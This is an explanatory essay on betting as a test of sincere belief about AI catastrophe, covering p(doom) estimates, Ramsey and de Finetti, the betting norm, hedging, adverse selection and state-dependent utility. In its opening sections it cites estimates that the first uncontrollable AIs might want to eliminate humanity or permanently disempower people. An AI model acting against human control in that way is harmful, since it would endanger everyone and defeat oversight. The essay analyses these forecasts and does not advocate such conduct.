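# Betting on AI catastrophe: wagers as a test of sincerity, and when declining one is reasonable

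## What a bet can reveal about a belief

A wager on AI catastrophe is a bet on whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Such wagers come up mostly in arguments about whether people believe the risk estimates they state. Some researchers say publicly that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, 20% or more, and some economists and bloggers answer that anyone who believes such a figure should be willing to put money on it. Both groups call the figure "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

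The argument intensified in 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had given 20% in June, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. In November Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote of a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would end normal life within a single year, as quoted in Dellinger's *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (2026).

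These figures estimate different things. Hubinger's is for extinction. Shlegeris's covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war. Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Some of the extra 24 points comes from human dictators and nuclear war, so his figure for AI catastrophe itself lies between 20% and 44%.

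In this dispute, a *pessimist* is someone who gives AI catastrophe a high probability. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is one; in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are also pessimists. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. A *moderate* takes the risk seriously but gives it a much lower probability, perhaps a few percent. A *sceptic* thinks the risk is negligible or the scenarios fanciful; the psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known example. These labels are relative. Alexander is a pessimist compared with Pinker, but considers himself more optimistic than the average person who thinks about AI safety. An estimate of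 10% is not unusual among specialists. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity.

The economist Tyler Cowen has recently been the most forceful in asking people who worry about AI catastrophe to back their belief with money. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he told them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if asset prices fall far enough. Few if any of them do, and Cowen suspects that deep down they sense it "really won't be that bad after all". His challenge reflects a general norm, which the economists Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan have defended, that people should back their public assertions with bets. Pessimists issue challenges too. Alexander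 dared Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker recalls declining because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth.

### Credence, odds and the break-even rule

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Odds express a probability in terms of money. At odds of 4 to 1 against an event, a person who stakes $1 on it gains $4 if it happens. Those odds correspond to a probability of one in five.

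Suppose a bettor loses *s* dollars if an event fails to happen and wins *w* dollars if it does. With a credence of *p* in the event, the bettor's expected gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*s*. This is above zero when *p*(*s* + *w*) is greater than *s*, so the bettor should accept when

*p* > *s* / (*s* + *w*).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. Someone who risks $100 to win $400 needs a credence above 100/500, or 20%, to expect a gain. At a credence of 30%, the same bet has an expected gain of $50, and at 10%, an expected loss of $50.

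The person on the other side risks $400 to win $100, and should accept if their credence in the event is below 20%. So two people can both expect to profit whenever the break-even probability falls between their credences. If a pessimist at 20% stakes $100 to win $900 from a sceptic at 1%, the bet breaks even at 10%. The pessimist expects to gain $100 on average and the sceptic $90, although they cannot both be right.

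The rule turns any stated probability into a price:

| Statement (2026) | Event | Probability | Winnings on a $100 stake at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, October | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% | $100 |
| Alexander, June | The first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity | 20% | $400 |
| Shlegeris, November | AI ends normal life within a year | "maybe 20%" | $400 |
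| Hubinger, September | Human extinction within a decade | over 10% | less than $900 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member, September | Catastrophic loss of human control within a year | 4% | $2,400 |

These are sums on paper, since a person who wins a bet on extinction has no use for the money.

Public challenges tend to obscure two implications. First, most of the people in the table think catastrophe will probably not happen on the terms they gave. Someone with a credence of 20% should turn down an even-money bet on doom, and doing so is no sign of bad faith. Second, a single bet sets only an upper or lower limit on a person's credence. Someone who accepts $400 against $100 has a credence of at least 20%, but it could be 21% or 90%. To narrow the range, a challenger has to vary the terms. If the same person refuses $300 against $100, which breaks even at 25%, their credence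 is between 20% and 25%.

### Kant, Ramsey and de Finetti

The idea that a bet can show what someone believes long predates the debate about AI. Near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual touchstone for telling whether an assertion is mere persuasion or real conviction. He observed that people often state things as if they had no fear of being wrong, until the offer of a bet makes them pause. Some turn out to be willing to stake one ducat but not ten. If asked to stake the happiness of their whole life, they would grow timid and discover that their belief was not strong enough. Kant concluded that this practical kind of belief comes in degrees, though he gave no way to measure them.

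The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed how to measure belief in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The old way was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey thought this fundamentally sound but inexact. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy or dislike gambling itself, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. He therefore replaced money with a scale of how much a person values whole outcomes, built up from the person's choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives B if a claim is true and C if it is false. Their degree of belief in the claim is then (A − C) / (B − C), where each letter stands for the value of that outcome. If A is worth 2, B is worth 10, and C is worth 0, their degree of belief is 20%.

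Ramsey saw formal wagers as only a special case of the bets people make whenever they act on a belief. Anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they thought it too unlikely. This partly answers Pinker's complaint, as quoted in Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), that numbers like Alexander's are "moods with decimal points". A number is more than a mood if it determines which risks a person will take, and on what terms. The challengers, however, doubt that p(doom) figures determine such choices.

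The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently and published it in 1937. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which the person would trade a ticket that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. The person names the price and an opponent then decides who buys and who sells, so naming a price that is too high or too low is costly. De Finetti showed that someone whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. For example, if someone prices a $100 ticket on catastrophe at $20 and a $100 ticket on no catastrophe at $90, an opponent can sell them both tickets for $110. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose $10 either way. The test detects only inconsistency, so a person who prices the tickets at $20 and $80 passes, as does one who prices them at $1 and $99.

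Public challenges are much cruder than this. The challenger usually picks both the side and the odds, and the other person can only say yes or no.

### What the measurement takes for granted

Inferring a person's credence from a bet requires several assumptions about that person. When an assumption fails, the odds the person will accept change even though their credence does not.

A bet accurately reveals the bettor's probability only if money is worth the same to them in every outcome. Fire insurance shows how badly this condition can fail. A homeowner who pays $1,000 for $200,000 of cover has in effect bet that the house will burn, at a break-even probability of 0.5%. Many homeowners who put the chance of a fire at 0.1% buy the policy anyway, because the money would matter far more to them after a fire. An observer who inferred their belief from the break-even probability would conclude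 that they thought a fire at least five times as likely as they do. A bet on catastrophe has the opposite effect and makes a pessimist seem less worried than they are.

The bettor must also expect to be paid. If the bettor stakes *s* to win *w* and the chance of payment is *q*, the break-even probability rises to *s* / (*s* + *qw*). For a $100 stake to win $400, a three-in-four chance of payment raises it from 20% to 25%. Someone with a credence of 22% should therefore accept the bet if payment is certain, but not if the chance of payment is three in four.

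Both sides also have to understand the terms in the same way. Suppose a sceptic had offered Shlegeris 4 to 1 on his November remark, and a major war broke out the next summer in which AI had played some unclear role. Shlegeris could fairly claim the money under his own wording, but a sceptic who had been thinking of extinction would feel cheated. Alexander's figures raise the same difficulty before anyone bets, because a challenger has to know whether to take his estimate as 20%, 44% or something in between.

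Last, the bettor must have no other stake in the result. An employee who holds shares in an AI company already has far more money at stake in the future of AI than a wager between bloggers would add, and might bet on disaster just to hedge those shares. Publicity is also a stake. A writer with a large audience could rationally make a $100 bet they expect to lose if taking it made them look brave. De Finetti dealt with the changing value of money by assuming small stakes. That is reasonable in theory, but it makes public bets less revealing because reputation more easily outweighs a small sum.

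### Sincerity, confidence and accuracy

People who call for bets often run together three different questions about a belief. One is *sincerity*, or whether the probability someone states matches the credence they hold. *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All* (Prediction Market Prof, 2026) attacks the industry's warnings on this ground, calling them "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for its truth. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth and hides it. A bet is a sensible tool against both, because it attaches a financial cost to any gap between what people say and what they believe. Someone who claims a 20% chance of catastrophe but privately believes 1%, and who stakes $100 on it at 4 to 1, should expect to lose $95 on average.

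Rounding can make a sincere person fail this test, though. Alexander admits that his real figure is probably a few points off 20%, depending on whether governments might pause AI development, and that he rounds it partly because people get annoyed at numbers like 18%. If he then refused a bet that breaks even at 19%, he would fail only because he had rounded. The test is worth using to find much larger gaps between stated and actual beliefs.

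Without bets, outsiders judge researchers' sincerity by their demeanour. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that the researchers mean what they say, but finds it very odd that they discuss a serious chance of extinction in such clinical prose, when most people who believed it would be distraught. Tone is weak evidence, though, because people can stay calm about dangers they take seriously, as surgeons do.

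*Confidence* covers both how high a credence is and how firmly the person holds it. The break-even rule measures only how high it is. Two people can both state 10%, one after years of study and the other as a guess, and both will accept the same small bet. But if the stake rises, as in Kant's example of the ducats, or a well-informed opponent is eager to take the other side, the person who guessed will back down first. This matters for p(doom) because many of the figures are closer to guesses than they sound. Axios remarks that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

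*Accuracy* is how well a credence fits the world, and willingness to bet is weak evidence of it. For example, a few lines after his remarks on ducats, Kant declared that he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if experience could settle the matter. We have no reason to doubt his sincerity, and he was extremely confident, but nobody has found any inhabitants.

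The result of a bet is evidence about whose forecast was more accurate, but a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. If it does not happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.24, because the second gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the first gave it 80%. If both repeat their one-year forecasts for five years and nothing happens, the factor grows to about 2.9, which is still far from decisive. A catastrophe might leave no one to assess the forecasts, but it would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

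The psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to name an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford also points out that waiting is not much use when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters that people would survive to observe, down to the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The same forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, which are moderate estimates. A good record on the smaller disasters would be a reason to take those estimates more seriously if large disasters arise in a similar way, but many pessimists think they would not.

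## The norm that assertions should be backed by bets

Under the *betting norm*, people should back their public assertions with bets. Its best-known defenders are the George Mason University economists Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan. Their colleague Tyler Cowen has argued against it for years because he thinks people's real bets are their investment portfolios. LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, has a similar rule that when someone proposes a bet, you should generally either accept it or change your belief until the bet no longer looks profitable.

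### Hanson's markets and Simon's metals

The modern argument for backing assertions with bets began with scientists. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right, and proposed betting as a remedy. His proposal had a precedent from about 1651, when practitioners of chemical medicine, shut out by the British medical schools, challenged orthodox physicians to a wager of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 sick poor people by lot, treat half each and count the funerals.

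Hanson wanted public markets in scientific claims, which he called idea futures. For $10, a bank would sell a pair of coupons, one paying $10 if a claim proved true and the other paying $10 if it proved false. People could then trade the coupons separately. If the first sold for $3.20, that price would imply a 32% chance that the claim was true. Hanson imagined how this might have helped Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and was told by other scientists that it was impossible. Wegener could have offered a token bet on his theory at odds of 4 to 1 against, which implies a chance of at least 20%. His critics would have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged, whereas they could ridicule him without risking any money.

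Researchers have since tried part of this. After a friend told her about Hanson's paper, the economist Anna Dreber set up a market on which psychology findings would survive a repeat of the experiment (Marginal Revolution, *Gambling Can Save Science*, 2015). A later project repeated 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Traders bet on the results beforehand, and their prices were a very good guide to which findings would hold up (Marginal Revolution, *Gambling Can Save Science*, 2018). Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that most bettors run no experiments and so contribute only opinions, but those opinions turned out to be informative. The replication markets support pooling the judgement of many willing traders, but they provide no evidence about a person who declines to trade.

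The model for a bet between two named opponents is the wager between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich had predicted demographic catastrophe in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and once wrote that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon offered to take that bet, or a more practical one on the price of raw materials, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the date. In 1980 Ehrlich and his colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation ten years later, and they would pay him if it cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

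Simon was also lucky. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that he would have won in only 38.4% of the possible periods between 1900 and 2008. Metal prices were a poor measure of what Ehrlich feared. He took the bet even though he thought renewable resources mattered more.

Simon is the favourite example among defenders of this norm, but he later turned down a less famous set of bets because he thought they tested the wrong thing. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including rising temperatures and shrinking cropland per person. Simon had predicted that people's lives would improve, and he compared the offer to betting on the condition of the track when he had made a forecast about the athletes. He would have lost 11 of the 15 bets, but his objection was still reasonable, since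 cropland per person can shrink simply because farmers grow more food on less land.

### Tabarrok's tax and Caplan's oath

Tabarrok gave the norm its slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Just before that year's US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver had offered a critic a bet. Silver's model favoured Barack Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, called the offer inappropriate and worried that it would make him look partisan. Tabarrok thought it should make him look impartial, because if Silver believed his model, he should be equally willing to bet on Obama or Mitt Romney at its odds, and could toss a coin to decide. Tabarrok suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, on a side chosen at random and revealed only after the election.

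That scheme would stop Silver caring who won, but it would do little to keep him honest. Suppose he thought Obama had a 75% chance but announced 90%. A ticket paying $100 if Obama won would cost $90. Silver would expect to lose $15 if the newspaper bought the ticket for him and to gain $15 if it sold one on his behalf. With the side chosen at random, his expected loss would be zero, and exaggerating would only make his pay slightly riskier. To penalise exaggeration properly, the newspaper would have to let an opponent choose the side, as in de Finetti's method.

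Tabarrok's general argument does not depend on this scheme. A bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who means what they say, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he added that betting, as a tax on bullshit, also reduces the supply of it, because people who expect a challenge will think harder and word their claims more carefully.

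Caplan goes further. He writes in Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools, but Hanson changed his mind and he now thinks "people who don't bet are knaves". He calls intellectuals who refuse to bet tricksters, frauds and eels, among other names. *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, 2012), modelled on an oath from *Game of Thrones*, sets out the rules he wants them to follow. A person who takes the oath promises to respond to any challenge by betting on their words, refining them or recanting. They must also give probabilities when asked, declare their caveats before the bet, pay promptly, and never shame a loser. Caplan ends by giving a 3% probability that something in the oath is wrong. A reader responded by asking for odds of 32 to 1, which are about the odds that 3% implies.

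### What the money adds

These arguments credit bets with four different effects: they force people to be precise, punish exaggeration, leave a record, and reveal what people think.

There is a strong case that betting makes claims more precise. Simon and Ehrlich started with whether England would survive and ended up betting on the prices of five metals by a set date. Friends who try to write down the terms of a bet sometimes discover that they don't disagree. But even defenders of the norm struggle with wording. The economist Art Carden offered to bet on whether there would be a betting norm in ten years, and immediately had to ask what would count as one (Carden 2013). People determined to exaggerate can also stay too vague to bet against. In a 2015 essay on Econlib, Caplan predicts that hyperbole would vanish from politics if everyone laughed at public figures who would not bet on their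 literal statements. A reader replied that a politician who says we can stand by while a country collapses or act and set things right has only listed possibilities, which leaves nothing to bet on.

How much a bet punishes exaggeration depends on the stakes. Someone who privately gives a claim 60%, announces 95%, and risks $95 to win $5 should expect to lose $35. That is a real loss, but a small one for a professor, and public bets are rarely larger. One reader worked out that a five-year, $100 bet of Caplan's put at risk "one family dinner every half-decade". Defenders answer that the main stake is reputation, because people forget bad predictions but remember lost bets. Caplan's promise never to shame a loser weakens this answer a little.

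Caplan puts the most weight on a bettor's record. Caplan (2016) lists his bets and their results, including $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not become the next US president. In *What a Bet Shows*, he concedes that a single win could be luck, like winning one tennis match, but argues that a long record works like a tennis ranking. He had won 14 bets out of 14 when he wrote this. How impressive that is depends on how likely he was to win each bet. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of winning all 14 would be about 1 in 16,000. If he had chosen bets he was 95% likely to win, it would be 49%. A record therefore has to include the odds. Winning safe bets at even money mostly shows that one's opponents were overconfident, which is also worth knowing.

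A person who dislikes betting can still make a precise prediction and leave a record of it by writing down a probability and a date. The American Prospect's *Pundit Accountability Project* raises the possibility of a media watchdog that would tally pundits' testable predictions and publish the results. Only the punishment for being wrong and the insight into private belief depend on stakes, and critics dispute the insight into belief most. Tabarrok holds that bets usually, but not necessarily, reveal what people think. Caplan goes much further in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), where he writes that people who refuse all bets know, deep down, that they do not know what they are talking about.

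### A tax on thinking aloud

Cowen worried that the norm would become a tax on ideas. Caplan (2009) quotes him and first replies that the tax would fall on false ideas. He then admits that it would also fall on thinking out loud, and finally narrows this to thinking out loud and refusing to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson had already made much the same distinction. He expected people to bet when they say "This is the way it is, why won't you agree?" but not when they offer an interesting idea to think about.

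This meets the objection in principle, because people can still speculate without betting as long as they say so. But the challenger may ignore the label, or use the challenge to change the subject. In March 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Barkley Rosser called this macho posturing and argued that the government's stimulus package could work even if growth fell short of an optimistic official forecast. Another reader answered that the quarrel had been about the forecast all along. Negotiating a bet would have forced Mankiw and Krugman to settle what they disagreed about, but a challenge can't do that if the other side ignores it.

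The economist Eli Dourado, who accepts most of Tabarrok's case, suggests in *Some points on betting* that the norm probably also intimidates people into repeating conventional views to avoid being asked to bet. That would be a loss, since some wild claims turn out to be true. Hanson's Wegener example offers a partial answer, because someone with an unpopular theory can bet on it at long odds without pretending to be sure. But this helps only people willing to put a number on a half-formed idea.

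### Bets as hedges

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a bet need not show what the bettor believes. He describes two bets he had made on whether US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. The economist Brad DeLong gave him 50 to 1 that it would not. Smith then took the opposite side with the investor Patrick Chovanec and gave him 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, Smith would lose one unit to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. If it passed 5%, he would collect 50 and pay 25. He could not lose, so the pair of bets made sense whatever he believed about inflation.

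His broader point is that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Suppose an umbrella seller and an ice-cream seller can each stake $100 to win $300 if next summer is wet. By the simple rule, the bet breaks even at 25%. But the umbrella seller will have $2,000 after a wet summer and $500 after a dry one, and the ice-cream seller the reverse. Assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to a person however much they have. A bettor who would own *A* if the event happened and *B* if it did not should then stake *s* to win *w* when

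*p* × ln((*A* + *w*) / *A*) > (1 − *p*) × ln(*B* / (*B* − *s*)).

| | Money if wet | Money if dry | Credence in a wet summer | True break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella seller | $2,000 | $500 | 30% | 61% | Refuses |
| Ice-cream seller | $500 | $2,000 | 15% | 10% | Accepts |

The person who thinks a wet summer more likely refuses to bet on it, because a loss would come in a year when the shop is already short of money. The other expects to lose $40 on average but takes the bet anyway, as insurance. Smaller stakes do not solve the problem. If each could stake $1 to win $3, the break-even probabilities would still be 57% and about 8%, because an extra dollar would still be worth four times as much in the bad year.

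People also bet to hedge against disappointment. Smith might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president so that he would have some consolation if she did. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of Smith's post recalled that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had spent years studying black holes, bet against their existence so that he would win something if they did not exist.

Caplan replies in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that hardly anyone thinks this way. Most people keep their money in separate mental compartments and rarely adjust their investments, so when they bet on inflation they think about inflation, not their other investments. Tabarrok adds that many bets can't be offset by other trades. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, which can't be traded on any market.

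Cowen answered this reply with Caplan's own earlier theory that people reason more carefully when they personally have more to lose by being wrong. If so, $100 bets should be a poor guide to considered belief. Cowen thought they were more like loyalty to a sports team, made mainly for pride. Still, $100 is more than most pundits risk on a prediction, and Tabarrok points out that prediction markets work well even with small stakes.

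Caplan is probably right about a professor who bets $100 on the unemployment rate, since the professor will be about equally well off whether the rate is 4% or 6%. Smith's argument has force when the event would greatly change the bettor's wealth or what money is worth to them. A challenger who wants to infer a belief from a bet should first check whether the event would have either effect.

### People who simply dislike betting

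The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he does not bet on his views. He compares people who challenge others to bet with boys who dare a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and call him scared when he refuses. The friend may be scared, but he may also be polite or kind. Sumner finds small bets a nuisance. He feels bad when he loses and when a friend loses to him, and he does not trust strangers to pay. Large bets would risk his wife's money as well as his own.

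Before the 2024 presidential election, Sumner wrote on his blog that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning, while betting markets put it at 60% to 65%. At 65%, a winning $100 bet would have earned him about $54, so by his own forecast his expected gain was about $15. He decided that this was not worth the trouble of opening an account. Many people would turn down $15 for an afternoon of paperwork, so his decision not to bet doesn't show that he doubted his forecast.

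Defenders of the norm can fairly answer some of these objections. Hanson could not imagine anyone being too cautious to risk $10 a year so that others could keep score. A token bet with a friend avoids the need to open an account or deal with an unreliable stranger, and most of the worry about what a spouse will think. But someone who hates betting will still hate it, and a $10 stake adds almost no information to a written forecast. Distaste for betting is a better explanation for refusing every bet than for refusing only some. A writer who happily bets on elections and football but never on their most alarming claim needs another explanation.

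### When the other side is eager

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of an offer to attract the people its maker should least want to deal with. Philo, a reader of Caplan's oath, saw this danger in promising to bet on all your opinions. Somebody nearly always knows more than you do, and those people will come forward on exactly the questions where they know you are wrong. Hanson similarly advises declining odd bets proposed by strangers, even if you cannot see how you would lose, because the offer itself suggests that they may know something you don't.

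The effect can be large. Suppose you give an event a 30% chance and someone offers you $400 against your $100. On those terms you expect to gain $50. Now suppose that half the people who might make such an offer already know the answer and make it only when the event will not happen, while the other half know nothing and always make it. If the event is going to happen, you will get an offer half the time. If it is not, you will always get one. Once you have received the offer, your credence should therefore be

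(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 17.6%.

That is below the bet's break-even probability of 20%, and you should now expect to lose about $12.

Public betting markets are partly meant to let better-informed traders profit from what they know. Hanson describes an imaginary laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the mass of a subatomic particle, keeps the result secret while it buys bets, then publishes the result and sells the bets for a $400,000 profit. The market price becomes more accurate, and a foundation that wants to know the answer subsidises the trading. A private bet has no such subsidy, so the less informed person pays. The norm could even encourage experts to hide what they know. Another reader of the oath asked what would stop a knowledgeable bettor from making deliberately bad arguments to lure opponents in.

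One of the readers who replied to Philo thought people should not make claims they would be afraid to bet on against an expert. That is too strict, since a person can reasonably give an event a 30% chance without being the best-informed person in the world. But someone who declines a bet because of adverse selection, the concern that the challenger may know better, should also lower their estimate, in the example to about 18%. If they keep announcing 30%, they are taking the challenger's possible knowledge into account when deciding whether to bet but ignoring it when stating their estimate. Adverse selection is the weakest excuse when the challenger has offered the same bet to everyone for years and published all the reasons for it, because the offer then reveals little that the other person could not already have known.

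## Why winning a bet on catastrophe may be worth nothing

A pessimist who bets on human extinction loses the stake if they are wrong and can't collect if they are right. Better odds don't help, because they only increase a payout the pessimist will never receive. A person should decline this bet whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, so a challenger learns nothing from the refusal.

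AI catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of human control, which people might survive, and even an extinction could leave the winner a few months to spend the money. Money might keep some of its value in either case. But people who expect to value money less after a catastrophe will demand much longer odds before they bet on one. Economists use the term *state-dependent utility* when the value of money depends on the outcome.

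### How pessimists come to look like moderates

Let *m* be the value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe, as a multiple of its value otherwise. Someone with a credence of *p* who stakes *s* to win *w* on catastrophe has an expected benefit of *pmw* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*s*. The bet is worth taking when

*s* / (*s* + *w*) < *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

The left side is the ordinary break-even probability. The right side is the credence an observer would infer from the person's bets by wrongly assuming that money kept its full value. For a pessimist with a credence of 30% who thinks a dollar would be worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe, the right side is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. This person would want to win more than $2,333 on a $100 stake, compared with $233 if money kept its value.

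| True credence | Looks like, if *m* = 0.5 | Looks like, if *m* = 0.1 | Looks like, if *m* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |

Even a challenger who varied the terms to find the pessimist's exact limit would learn only the combined effect of *p* and *m*. A limit that suggests a credence of 4.1% could come from a moderate who has that credence and expects money to keep its value after a catastrophe. It could also come from a pessimist at 30% who expects a dollar to be worth ten cents by then, or one at 81% who expects it to be worth one cent.

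Lowering the stakes does not help, just as it did not help with the umbrella seller. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that de Finetti's small payoffs are enough only if the rest of the bettor's fortune is unrelated to the event. Nobody's fortune meets that condition for AI catastrophe.

Replacing the bet with a choice between lottery tickets, a method covered in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), doesn't help either. Suppose one ticket pays $1,000 if there is a catastrophe, and another has a known 5% chance of paying $1,000 whether or not there is one. The pessimist, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, should choose the 5% ticket if a dollar would be worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe. The catastrophe ticket is then worth 0.3 × $100, or $30, to them, and the 5% ticket is worth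 0.05 × (0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $100), or $36.50.

### The surgeon's wife

The standard example comes from a letter from the game theorist Robert Aumann to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory was a way to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Baccelli (2015) develops it in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she would like his real estimate of her chances before deciding whether to go ahead. A decision theorist tries to get this estimate by having him bet.

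Suppose Mr Smith thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If she died, he would give up his more ambitious plans, so the value of money to him would grow only with its square root. He can place a $100 prize on her death or on another event that he considers 10% likely and that can happen only if she lives. He chooses the other event, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. With a $9 prize he chooses her death, because 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is only 0.9. The theorist would conclude from the first choice that he thinks her death is less than 10% likely, and from the second that he thinks it is more than 10% likely. A pessimist's choices could be just as inconsistent, because they might want a few thousand dollars for one last trip but have no time to enjoy spending the next million.

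Baccelli also describes an expert on a foreign election who believes a particular candidate will win, but considers that candidate such an irreversible disaster for the country that no payoff afterwards would matter. Anyone who judged the race by the expert's bets would get it badly wrong. The expert's position is very close to the pessimist's, even though the disaster doesn't involve extinction.

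Savage had no answer. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) quotes his reply to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along. Some theorists have since argued that the problem hardly matters, because a probability inferred from someone's choices will predict their other choices whether or not they believe it. Tsakas answers that we often consult experts to find out what they believe. Someone who challenges a pessimist to bet also wants to find out what the pessimist believes.

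To get around this problem, Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment to recover a participant's true probability. Tsakas notes that it does so only in the limit, as the sums of money grow without bound. An experimenter with a limited budget therefore can't recover the probability exactly, and the method is useless if the participant will be dead when the money is due.

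Tsakas's method is to have people bet on something other than the event itself. In his example, a man is paralysed and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovery. She would value money more if he recovered and could enjoy it with her. He enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which one he got. She can therefore make two bets that he got the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he does not. Within each bet, a dollar won and a dollar lost are worth the same to her, so *m* cancels out.

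Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. Her bets should then imply a 25% chance that he had the placebo if he recovers, and 56.25% if he does not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these must average to the known 50%, so she must put his overall chance of recovery at 20%. Her original belief about his chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10%.

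The method does not work for extinction, because one of its two bets would count only if everyone were dead. The other bet alone is not enough to work out a person's probabilities. A figure of 56.25%, for example, could come from someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance without the drug and a 30% chance with it, or from someone who thinks the chances are 55% and 65%.

Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use evidence beyond people's choices, such as what they say they would prefer in hypothetical situations. The challenger proposed a bet because they did not trust what the pessimist said, but to interpret the pessimist's response to the offer, they have to ask what money would be worth after a catastrophe and believe the reply.

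These problems apply to bets that pay after the event. A sceptic can instead pay at the start, which gives the pessimist extra money "during the Last Days", as Caplan puts it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. But the pessimist then has to decide whether to spend the money or save it for repayment. Cowen's put options could also pay early, if markets fell well before the end.

### Abundance, unemployment and donations

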